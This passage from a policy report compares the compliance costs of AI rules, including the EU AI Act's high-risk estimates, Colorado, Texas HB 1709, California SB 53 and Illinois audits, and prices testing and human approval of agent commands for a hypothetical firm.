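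Requiring agents to be registered would affect far more companies than a law on frontier models, because it would cover every business that runs or hires an agent. The duty could be very light, though. Hadfield's separate proposal for a registry of frontier models would require disclosure to the government but no particular tests.

### What compliance costs

Estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's high-risk rules differ widely. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or about 5% to 9% of the system's price in total. The Commission had paid outside consultants for the supporting study. The same year, the Center for Data Innovation estimated that a small or medium-sized company deploying a high-risk system could pay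 up to €400,000, and that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The center belongs to a think tank that takes money from technology companies.

Much of the gap for a single company depends on whether it already has a *quality management system*, a documented set of procedures for designing and checking its products. A medical device maker usually has one, while a small software firm may have to build one from scratch. Both estimates are forecasts that nobody has been able to check against actual costs, because the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027.

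Colorado published no figures on what its new rules would cost, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained, so there is no such estimate to compare.

Like Samuel Hammond, Ball and Ramakrishnan object that rules on AI use cover a great many businesses. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affects access to jobs, loans or other services. They argue that an employer advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They don't estimate how many businesses would be covered, and Williams and colleagues leave the economic effects of regulating downstream developers to later research.

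The cost of complying with the state frontier laws depends on what a company already does. According to the Legislature's findings in SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law adds less to their costs than to a newcomer's. At the $224,000 worked out earlier for checking one ability on one simulated network, five tests would cost about $1.1 million. In Illinois, companies will also have to pay for a yearly audit from 2028.

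The same test would burden firm D much more. If a law made D test its whole service every time C changed its agents, and C changed them monthly, D would spend about $2.7 million a year, or 9% of its revenue. Having an employee approve each command to outside equipment would cost D roughly one salary, and would have saved the vaccine if the employee had asked what the command did.
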